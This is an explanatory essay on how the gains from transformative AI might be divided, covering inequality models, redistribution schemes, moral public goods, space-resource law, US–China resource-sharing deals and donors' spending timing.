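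L Rudolf L also expects people's starting positions to become harder to change. Many people who have changed the world began with little money and succeeded through their own work, which will no longer be possible when AI does the work better. Political redistribution may not make up for this. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

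Poverty isn't his main concern. If American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving 1% of it to foreigners would provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. The doublings would take eight years in an economy that doubled every six months. The better version of the future he describes resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everybody lives well, but hardly anybody without capital can affect the wider world.

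The argument about states applies to owners too. A government that no longer needs its workers has little need of most of its shareholders either, and if it controls an AI army it could take their property. Capital therefore brings lasting power only if something protects it. An organiser's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, about a meeting in July 2025, says the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

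People can also have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and still get a good deal from most democracies because they vote, though it also helps that younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. L Rudolf L accepts that democracy is the best thing in people's favour, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

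### Saving to get ahead before arrival

If the wealth people hold when transformative AI arrives determines who controls it, they have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what happens when everyone realises this.

In the model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now supplies it, and a number called λ sets how strongly each household's share depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, all households get equal shares. A household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour at λ = 1 and about 21% more at λ = 2. Nobody knows the arrival date, so households rely on probabilities based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra or the forecasting site Metaculus.

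With λ = 0, the one-year interest rate is about 3%. With λ = 1, it rises to 9.85% on Cotra's forecast and 16.34% on Metaculus's, which puts more weight on early arrival. Raising λ to 4 adds only another one or two percentage points. Interest rates rise because owning capital gives a household a claim on future AI labour and lending money doesn't, so lenders want compensation for giving up that claim. Households all save heavily, but none gets ahead of the others because they start with the same wealth and make the same choice.

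The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It has households saving around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real households disagree about AI, can't all borrow freely and mostly don't plan the way the model assumes. The fixed supply of AI labour is an even bigger simplification, because companies can build more data centres, which makes the contest less zero-sum. Since the households are identical, the model can't show how far inequality would grow.

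λ describes how AI labour is divided after arrival, but people respond beforehand to the division they expect. If a government could credibly promise equal shares, the extra saving would stop at once, years before anyone received any AI labour. The promise would have much less effect if voters expected the next government to break it.

### Ways to change the division

Lack of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to sharing the gains. In the middle column of the earlier example, owners receive 409 and workers have lost 36. A tax of about 9% on owners' income would restore workers' former income. Restoring their old 64% share of total income would take a tax of about 62%, which owners would presumably resist much more strongly.

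| Method | Can people still adopt it after arrival? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and transfers | Yes, while governments can still tax the owners | Each new government can cut them, and foreigners get little |
| Public or universal ownership of capital | Yes, but buying in may cost far more | Governments can raid a fund, and individuals can sell their shares |
| Shares of computing power | Yes, if the state can buy or requisition capacity | Wide access to dangerous systems, and chips that wear out |
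| Pledges by AI companies | Only before a company expects to win | Enforcement against a very powerful company |

Taxes and transfers are the easiest to leave for later, because governments already collect taxes and pay pensions and unemployment benefits. But taxes and transfers work badly across borders. An AI company might put people out of work in a hundred countries and pay most of its tax in one. Korinek notes that there is no effective way to compensate whole countries that lose from technological change.

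Public ownership gives people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on a vote every year. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. A US law of July 2025 is a small step towards universal ownership. It puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At around 3.6 million births a year, this costs about 0.01% of national income. The payments would have to be far larger to replace wages, and people who are already adults get nothing.

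Buying shares in AI companies early is cheaper if AI succeeds. A tenth of a company costs $100 billion when the company is valued at $1 trillion, and $2 trillion if its value later reaches $20 trillion. But a fund that buys early also takes the risk that the company fails. A government could avoid the purchase price by allowing or requiring companies to pay some of their tax in new shares. It could start at any time, as long as it was strong enough to collect the tax.

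Shares of computing power would let people own some AI labour directly. Maresca describes λ = 0 as the case where the government might give each household an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labour. Sam Altman floated a similar idea, "universal basic compute", in 2024. People would need a right to a share of whatever capacity exists at the time, since any particular chip is obsolete within a few years. They could use their shares for their own research, businesses or political campaigns, which might preserve some of the influence that L Rudolf L expects them to lose. Most would probably rent their shares out, and the scheme would then work much like a cash payment. It could also conflict with restrictions on who may use dangerous models. Governments have so far tried much narrower schemes, such as a US pilot programme that has offered researchers computing time since 2024.

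Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company would make a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they became extreme by historical standards. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Unlike most tax revenue, the money could go to people in any country.

The pledge is cheap only while the windfall is unlikely. Suppose a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $200 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, which it might accept for better relations with employees, customers and governments. Once the windfall arrives, the cost is the full $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law permits the pledge partly because its expected cost to shareholders is low, so directors who waited until the profits were in sight would find the pledge harder to justify.

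Promises made before transformative AI arrives can also be dropped before they take effect. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring that left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. That stake could still be worth a huge amount, but the nonprofit no longer stands to receive everything above a limit. A pledge meant to last until transformative AI arrives needs an outside party with the right to enforce it and the money to go to court.

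Another approach is to influence which technologies companies build. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied how to favour innovations that increase the demand for workers, such as AI assistants that make employees more productive. This has to happen before AI can do every part of a job, because after that the worker has no tasks left for an assistant to help with.

### Whether competition would squeeze out welfare

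Even companies that dislike the results of automation may find it hard to hold back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose workers are also customers. When one of N firms automates, it keeps all the savings on wages but bears only 1/N of the lost spending. Suppose there are ten firms, and replacing a worker saves $30,000 but reduces spending across the market by $50,000. The firm loses only $5,000 of sales, so it automates, although the ten firms together end up $20,000 worse off. More competition makes the problem worse. The argument is weaker if owners spend the extra profits on the same firms' products, but even then one firm's restraint would achieve little.

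States may face similar pressure. At the July 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) outlines their argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives an advantage to societies that spend less on their people.

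The talk's first steps are fairly obvious, but its conclusion depends on whether looking after people makes a state stronger or weaker, which can change. The talk therefore seems neither full of platitudes nor clearly wrong, though Schaeffer, who attended, couldn't tell which of the two it was. Over the past two centuries, looking after people mostly made states stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise credit peaceful competition with much of human progress, but warn that it could now push societies to hand over functions to AI whether or not people benefit in the long run.

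Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, replied to MacInnes in the next talk using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones multiply. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that states can reach a stable balance that preserves welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two are competing. Two rivals can keep such a balance by matching each other's welfare cuts. If China reduced pensions to buy weapons, the United States would do the same, and neither would gain. With fifty states, none can punish one offender without starting a general decline in welfare.

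The United States and China are far enough ahead in AI that the two-state case is worth taking seriously. But states won't necessarily find a good balance just because one exists, and a third country or a large company could upset it.

The size of the disadvantage also depends on whether a state promises its people a fixed share of output or a fixed standard of living. Suppose two economies would each grow 30% a year if they reinvested everything. One does, and the other spends 8% of its output on citizens who no longer work. If the second keeps spending 8%, it grows 27.6% a year, and after 30 years its rival is 75% larger. If it instead keeps the payments at their original level, they soon become a tiny fraction of output, and the rival never gets more than 9% ahead. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to the promise of a fixed share than to the promise of a fixed standard of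 living.

Even keeping the same standard of living could become expensive, because AI systems and their owners may compete with other people for land, energy and food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a 2018 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz that considers a future in which AI multiplies so quickly that people can't afford basic necessities and are too weak to defend their property.

### Things that all the owners value

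Even if none of this happens, and ownership ends up spread among many people who care at least a little about others, they could still spend almost nothing on things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses "moral public good" to mean something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries. Each of them wants it to exist but would prefer that somebody else pay for it.

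In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving a coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax makes every noble give a coin, each still gives up only one, but the peasants receive a thousand. To each noble, that is worth ten times the coin he gave up, so he can sensibly vote for the tax even though he would refuse to donate on his own.

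Forethought applies this to a very rich future with 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. Each person values three things according to the formula

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is spending on that person's basic needs and comforts, y is spending on a private project that nobody else cares about, such as simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The first dollars of x matter a great deal, but each further dollar matters less. A dollar of y is worth 5 billion times as much to its owner as a dollar of g.

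| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting alone, an owner gets 0.025 from a dollar spent privately and practically nothing from a dollar spent on the shared good. If all 10 billion owners agree to spend a dollar each on the shared good, the total is worth 0.05 to each of them, more than the private project, so they all switch. With fewer than 5 billion owners they wouldn't switch, which is why Forethought wants power spread widely as well as some means of acting together. If people were less selfish and valued the shared good a thousandth as much as the private one, just over a thousand owners would be enough.

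Forethought found that voluntary contracts are an unreliable way to fund shared goods, even with AI to negotiate them. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails when one person refuses. If it instead needs 9,000 signatures out of 10,000, one person's signature makes the difference only if exactly 8,999 others sign, so most people would do better not to sign and to hope that enough others do. People who can edit their own values might even stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought thinks the best method at present is a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on what they vote for, although minorities then pay for things they don't want.

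Another, much stranger possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe or multiverse contains huge numbers of people who reason alike, someone who funds a shared good gets evidence that the others do too. On some theories of rational choice, this gives even a dictator with nobody on Earth to bargain with a reason to pay. It removes the temptation to let others pay, but only for people who accept those theories.

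The result depends on how people value things. Many people today seem to give away a fairly fixed fraction of their money, however much good each dollar does. If that continues, joint funding won't lead them to give more. If people instead grow tired of private luxuries, broad ownership without coordination can be the worst arrangement for the shared good, because a single owner runs out of selfish wishes sooner than 10 billion owners do. Popular causes can also be bad. Forethought gives the example of people coordinating to punish wrongdoers excessively.

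Voters can wait until well after transformative AI arrives to choose which shared goods to fund, and by then they may have better advice. The power to tax is harder to postpone, because a government that already taxes the largest owners of AI only has to continue, while one that waits would have to persuade or force people who may own most of the world's computing power to start paying.

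## Dividing space resources, and agreements made before the winners are known

Taxes and dividends divide up what people already own. But almost all the energy, matter and territory that people might one day use is beyond Earth, and nobody owns it yet. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Roughly 10 billion galaxies may be within reach, more than one for every person alive today, and each has something like 100 billion stars. An intelligence explosion could make resources beyond Earth usable within years or decades.

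### Why the first to arrive might keep what they take

Inside the Solar System, whoever builds first on a large scale could outgrow everyone else. A country that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth, and it could dominate other countries without attacking them. Countries have sometimes kept land they took during a temporary lead. Russia grew from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire about 50 times larger by 1900, partly through better weapons, and modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land.

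Space may not decide who comes out ahead, though. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage before expanding into space. If so, rules about asteroids would come too late to affect who wins, but they might still affect how much the winner takes.

A first mover is unlikely to lack the energy to expand beyond the Solar System, since small probes would need very little of the Sun's output. A probe would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building at its destination, not people.

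A short head start decides who reaches a nearby star first. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 10.1 years to reach a star 10 light-years away, and light takes 10, so no rival that launches six weeks later can overtake it. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive there nearly 23,000 years before one travelling at 99%, for about three and a half times the energy. A lead of a few years is therefore worth very little unless the leader also has the fastest probes or can stop others from launching.

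Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether somebody could stop launches by filling Earth's orbit with debris. At present, about one launch in two million would have a mission-ending collision, because a rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded zone. If accidental collisions made orbit 500,000 times more dangerous, each launch would suffer 0.25 mission-ending collisions on average, and e^(−0.25), or 78%, of launches would get through. This would make launching about 28% more expensive but would not prevent it.

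Deliberately released debris is more worrying. By Forethought's formula, 10,000 tonnes of one-millimetre fragments would stop about four in five unshielded rockets, if every hit were fatal. But rockets can carry shields, the fragments would keep falling out of orbit, and other countries would notice someone launching thousands of tonnes of them.

Reaching a star system first is also no use unless the settlers can hold it. The usual argument that they could is that an attacker would have to cross an enormous distance for little gain, and that defenders could surround the system with dust. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a single gram of dust releases about as much energy as 130 kilotons of TNT. An attacker could slow down to avoid this, but that would give the defenders more time to prepare. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) makes an argument from deterrence, that any civilisation that strikes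 another has to fear that the survivors will strike back. Deterrence doesn't protect anyone whose enemy is too advanced to be hurt, and latecomers facing a first mover might be in that position. Settlers may well be able to hold their systems against equals, but nobody has been able to test any of this, so permanent ownership of the stars is only a reasonable guess.

### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

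The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002), which more than 110 countries have ratified, including every major spacefaring one. It allows every country to explore and use space freely (Article I), but forbids them to claim territory there by declaring sovereignty, occupation or any other means (Article II). Countries must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space (Article VI), so a billionaire can't escape the treaty by acting privately.

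The treaty doesn't make clear whether people can own what they dig up. According to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*, the US Congress decided in 2015 that Americans can. Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) reports that Luxembourg, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil have also been writing laws on space resources. Since 2020 the United States has promoted the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles under which extracting resources doesn't count as claiming territory and operators can set up safety zones around their sites. By October 2026, 76 countries had signed them. A stricter 1979 agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but no major space power joined it.

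This gap matters much more at a large scale. Under Article VIII, owners keep whatever they build on a celestial body. A company that covered an asteroid with mines would own the mines and, under American law, the metal, though nobody would own the asteroid itself. Everyone else would still have a right of free access to the asteroid, but the company could already have taken all the metal. A country can also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice (Article XVI). Leaving would embarrass a country that needed allies, but that embarrassment wouldn't deter a country about to dominate the world.

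A small version of the problem is already developing on the Moon. The United States and China both want permanent bases near the south pole, which probably has water ice, and NASA plans to finish a $20 billion outpost there by 2032. A UN official pointed out in a lecture covered by the Daily Tribune that the useful areas are small. Governments that rarely talk to each other could easily come into conflict over them. According to the Belfer Center's *new space race*, those who arrive first may also gain influence over who gets access later. A UN working group has been discussing the law of space resources since 2022.

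### Delaying settlement beyond the Solar System

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests delaying the largest claims to space resources. New space laws could include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, or one allowing such travel only for science. MacAskill thinks an advocate could perhaps get a clause like this into a law without much resistance. Governments don't take rapid expansion into space seriously, so a clause would be easy to add, although a proper negotiation would be hard to start for the same reason.

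Probes would take around 30 billion years to reach most of the reachable galaxies, so a ten-year delay would lengthen the journey by only one part in three billion. A decade of thought would be worth that delay even if it improved the division only very slightly. Delay would have much greater drawbacks inside the Solar System, because people alive today could use the energy there and a country that broke a ban could gain up to a billion times the sunlight that Earth receives.

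A ban on interstellar probes would also be easiest to enforce early. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least about a thousandth of the energy the world now uses in a year, and nobody could hide using that much today. The same amount would be trivial for an industry spread across the Solar System.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, given the commercial and military reasons to go ahead. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. But no allocation rule is neutral. Forethought points out that if whoever reaches the stars first can keep them, they go to whoever is most powerful at the time, and if governments auction them, they go to whoever is richest. Once the parties know where they stand, each will favour the rule that suits it, which is a good reason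 to choose the rule beforehand.

### Deals that depend on not knowing the outcome

Fin Moorhouse argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, March 2026) that some agreements, like insurance, have to be made before the outcome is known. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy agreed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one agreed afterwards. An intelligence explosion would quickly answer many open questions, and deals that depended on those answers being unknown would no longer be possible.

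In a deal about shares, two parties agree in advance how to divide resources because neither knows which of them would otherwise end up with nearly everything. Moorhouse's main example is an agreement between the United States and China to split future resources.

A deal that depends on the total amount of resources works differently. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal chances, depending on whether governments open space to private owners. Annie values every unit equally. Bob mainly wants to avoid having little, so going from 10 to 20 matters as much to him as going from 50 to 100. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the total is large and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small. The deal raises the amount Annie can expect on average from 55 to 66. Bob now gets either 70 or 18, which is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6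 without the deal.

People could also make deals that depend on which moral view turns out to be right. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, and that if so, each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben gives the view the same odds but doesn't care whether it is right. Without a deal, each will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the view turns out to be right, in return for 6 of hers if it turns out to be wrong. His expected holding rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. With many trading partners, she could raise it to roughly nine times the original 545. Even with higher stakes, she could never get past ten times what she would expect without a deal, because a bet at fair odds on a 10% chance can multiply her resources by at most ten.

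Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben let a future AI model, from a developer they both trust, decide whether the moral view is right. They would agree on the exact question and date, and cancel the deal if the model reaches no clear answer. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because AI's philosophical judgement may still be unreliable, and large bets on moral truth would give the bettors a reason to influence the model's training.

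### The United States and China

In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources now. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls back to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so the value of r units is

u(r) = log₁₀(r).

If the United States wins with probability p, its expected utility from racing is

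p × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1) = 4p.

A guaranteed amount r is as good as racing with probability p of winning when log₁₀(r) = 4p, or r = 10^(4p). At even odds, r is 10², or 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much, so both would prefer it to racing. But both would rather race than stay at 10 units for ever. In this model, a treaty that only froze the competition would therefore fail, while one that shared the gains could succeed.

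The United States will accept an equal split as long as log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70, is at least 4p, where p is its chance of winning. So p can be at most about 0.925. China wins with probability 1 − p, and the same limit applies to its chance of winning. An equal split therefore suits both sides only if p is between about 0.075 and 0.925. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but it has to favour the side more likely to win.

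| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over | Would both accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | No |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay that a guaranteed 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. In Moorhouse's model, a United States with an 80% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 16%.

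The model also implies that the two sides should settle early. Suppose p is 0.8 today, and next year's news will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chances. The two sides have 8,409 units to bargain over today. If they wait until next year, they will have either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685, which is over 700 fewer than today. If the leader may want to hold out for better terms, the weaker side can offer it a larger part of the gains to settle now.

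These results depend heavily on the assumption that each side values the logarithm of its resources. If each side valued the square root instead, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units, and an equal split would suit both only if each side's chance of winning were between about 0.3 and 0.7. If they valued every unit equally, there would be nothing to gain from splitting. Real governments may also disagree about the odds. With logarithms, both sides could believe they had a 90% chance of winning and still prefer an equal split. With square roots, both would reject an equal split if each believed its chance was 71%, and rivals in an arms race could easily both believe that. A leader who mainly wants to dominate the other country might refuse any split.

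### The case for reflecting first

Moorhouse thinks a split would be good for the world as well as for the two powers. Two systems could trade and learn from each other, and people would have an alternative to a single ruler's values. But nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and divided the lands beyond Europe between them, with little idea of what was there and without consulting the inhabitants. This helped keep the peace between them, but France and England ignored the line.

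The parties themselves could also make bad deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People could sell their claims on the stars in the same way, and those who could no longer earn a living by working would have no way to buy them back. The problem is that people might later realise they should never have made the deal, given what they knew at the time, rather than that they lost a fair bet.

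These worries apply most strongly to deals between individuals, especially bets on moral questions they have barely begun to think about. They apply less to a split between great powers, because a country guaranteed half the resources can still spend decades deciding how to use them, while the loser of a winner-takes-all race would have none to use. Moorhouse also considers deals between major powers the most promising, though the hardest to achieve.

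### Making a deal hold

No court can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so each would need another reason to comply. They could agree to grow at the same pace, with each side retaliating against small breaches before they become large ones. This works only if each can see what the other is building and no single breach is decisive. American and Soviet arms treaties worked roughly this way, using satellites and inspections to check compliance. One limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

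The model gives a rough idea of how good enforcement has to be. If a side that is guaranteed 5,000 units cheats, it takes the original gamble and gets 10,000 units if it succeeds or 1 if it fails. It gains by cheating only if its chance of success is above 92%, so inspectors don't have to catch every breach. But the deal would collapse if one side could secretly build something almost certain to win, which is Moorhouse's main worry about this approach.

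Each side could also have an AI system enforce the treaty, provided the other side could verify the system. It might respond proportionately to each breach by the other side, or damage its own country's industry if its own government cheated.

The two powers could jointly build a third party to enforce the deal. Moorhouse imagines a military force, run by AI systems bound to the treaty, that is strong enough to stop either power. Anyone who captured it could rule the world, so it would need to be extraordinarily hard to tamper with. The powers might instead gradually merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, until breaking away would do too much harm to either. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

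Courts can enforce private deals, but this helps only in some cases. If governments auction the stars, Annie and Bob can put money in escrow today and the winner can use it to bid. Such an auction is less far-fetched than it sounds, since people treated the first serious proposal to auction the radio spectrum as a joke, and the first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million. If governments instead give every citizen a certificate for a share of the stars, the certificates may be worth far more than all existing wealth. Annie and Bob would then have to promise income they don't yet have, and common-law courts generally won't enforce such promises. If nobody is allowed to sell space resources, people can trade only their political influence over how society uses them.

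### Caps, voiding rules and end dates

The simplest protection against foolish deals is a cap on stakes. Limiting stakes to 10% of a person's future resources would limit their losses to the same amount, and might preserve much of the benefit. In a large market at fair odds, Ava could stake 5 of the 50 units she will have if her moral view is wrong, and receive 45 extra units if it is right. This would still raise the good she expects to do by about 80%.

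Moorhouse also suggests that a court or a future AI model could void deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. This would be hard to do fairly, because whoever loses from a deal has an incentive to claim it was unwise.

Governments could set an end date for any agreement on dividing space resources. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. MacAskill wants major new laws to lapse unless legislators renew them. His example is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Permanent agreements replaced them nine years later.

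An end date can defeat the purpose of a deal about shares. If a 20-year treaty expires when the United States has a 99% chance of winning a new race, China will be bargaining from the position shown in the last row of the table. Both sides might also spend the treaty's final years racing to be stronger when it expires. Temporary terms make more sense for rules on how people may use space than for the basic split.

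### If the winner breaks its promise

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of Moorhouse's paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. This is probably the best argument against such deals. Once one side is nearly certain to win, the 92% threshold no longer restrains it, and the loser has to rely on goodwill or enforcement systems that the winner can't switch off.

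A smaller promise would be easier to keep. If the winner had to hand over only a tenth of its 10,000 units, each side would have an even chance of ending up with 9,000 units or 1,001. In Moorhouse's model, that gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000. Without a deal it was worth 100, so promising a tenth raises its value 30-fold, compared with 50-fold for an equal split. The winner would also have less to gain by cheating. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, breaking the promise would make sense only if it were about 99% sure of success. The two governments would probably do better to start with something like this than with an equal split.

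### Agreements that leave some terms for later

Cullen O'Keefe, who helped develop the Windfall Clause, examined these agreements as a lawyer in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019). In Moorhouse's examples, the parties can list the possible outcomes and write a clause for each. O'Keefe worried about outcomes that nobody has thought of, or that are so unfamiliar that the agreement's wording no longer makes sense.

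O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to accept certain later decisions, within limits they also set now. Existing law offers several ways to do this. An option would let a small country buy the right to a share of space resources at a fixed price, and the seller could not withdraw the offer. The parties could write a standard such as "fair access" where they can't yet write a number. They could give an arbitrator the power to make binding rulings, or list the circumstances in which they must renegotiate. The law can also release people from a contract when circumstances change dramatically. O'Keefe's example is someone who rents a neon sign just before wartime restrictions on lighting at night begin.

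One commenter worried that this flexibility would help whoever became most powerful, just when the world most needs that party to keep its earlier promises. O'Keefe replied that later decisions would fill in the terms without changing them, but accepted that the risk of abuse will sometimes be too high. The risk is serious for a deal about shares, because a victorious United States could argue that an intelligence explosion was a dramatic enough change to release it from the treaty. A careful treaty would fix the percentages, state that winning does not release a country from its obligations, and leave an arbitrator to decide what counts as a resource.

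### A convention at the start of the explosion

MacAskill would leave much more for later. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026), he proposes that the United States commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when that point had come. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on space resources, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, the protection of democracy, and other urgent issues. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

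By then the danger should be obvious to more governments, and AI systems should give better advice than they do now. A known event would also give officials and researchers something to prepare for. MacAskill expects the leading country to be more than a month ahead, so it could pause without losing its lead. He would hold the convention before that country became too strong for others to put pressure on it, for example by withholding essential equipment.

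A month is very short, given that delegates took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945 and began with a draft that the great powers had already prepared. MacAskill expects that governments would do much of the work beforehand, as countries often do before a constitutional convention. The essay *carving up the future* suggests that outsiders write "seed documents" now, in the hope that negotiators under pressure will borrow from them.

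The convention might also come too late for a deal about shares. In Moorhouse's model, if the American chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 before the convention meets, the units left to bargain over fall from 9,800 to 3,689, and the United States will no longer accept an equal split. MacAskill himself expects the United States would probably make the main decisions. The convention seems a good place to work out detailed rules for space, but the two powers would need to promise each other a minimum share well before it met.

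Many governments don't expect an intelligence explosion. One commenter on the proposal thought most of these governments would consider such a treaty a waste of time, but that some might make larger concessions because they didn't expect to have to honour them. Their doubts would make it easier to get signatures now, but governments that signed for that reason would have a strong motive to back out once the explosion began.

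## Whether donors should spend before arrival or save for later

Donors who want to fund work on these problems, from aligning AI systems to drafting space treaties, also have to decide when to spend. If they give now, they can fund work that has to happen before transformative AI arrives. Those who invest instead should have more money later and may know better how to use it, but the important decisions could already have been made.

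### What two earlier models assumed

Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* presents a simple model of this choice. The model treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor, who decides once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If the donor hasn't funded enough by the time it arrives, everyone dies. If they have, humanity survives and the donor can spend the remaining money on other good things.

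In this model, if the median arrival date for AGI is ten years away, the donor does best by spending 5% of the money a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't appeared. If the median is about 2050, spending peaks at around 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the donor spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Even 5% a year seems slow for someone who expects AGI within a decade or so. The rate is this low because money left over after a good outcome still has value in the model, equal to the logarithm of the amount. A donor who ends up with 50 units instead of 100 loses only 15% of the value, because ln 50 is 85% of ln 100. Spending half the money on research is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival from 50% to at least 59%. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, so any improvement in the chance of survival justified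 more spending, and the best choice in some cases was to spend everything.

The exact percentages don't mean much because they depend on the unit used to measure money. If the same fortune counts as 10,000 units instead of 100, halving it reduces the value by only 7.5%, and it becomes worth spending half the money to raise survival from 50% to 55%. Dickens calls this a toy model and mainly wanted to check the intuition that people who expect AGI sooner should spend faster, which the model does support.

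Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend much faster spending, usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year. They estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. The funder in their model builds up safety research and influence over AI developers, and tries only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, so money left over afterwards counts for nothing. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. If the median date for AGI is 2030 and making it safe is hard, the funder should spend about 35% a year. In a middle case, with a median of 2040, the figure is about 12%.

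Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if funders received a warning shortly before AGI. A six-month warning that let funders spend a tenth of their money raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and a one-year warning that let them spend a fifth raised it by 56%. The funder also spent more before the warning, which surprised Cook and Corlouer because the prospect of a warning would seem to favour saving. So even if spending just before AGI is very valuable, donors shouldn't necessarily spend little until then.

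Based on Cook's guesses, a funder loses more by wrongly assuming that AGI is far off than by wrongly assuming that it is close. In a follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considers a funder who is nearly certain that AGI is some way off, then learns that it is close and changes plan. The change raises the funder's expected success by 40%. A funder who makes the opposite discovery gains only 20%.

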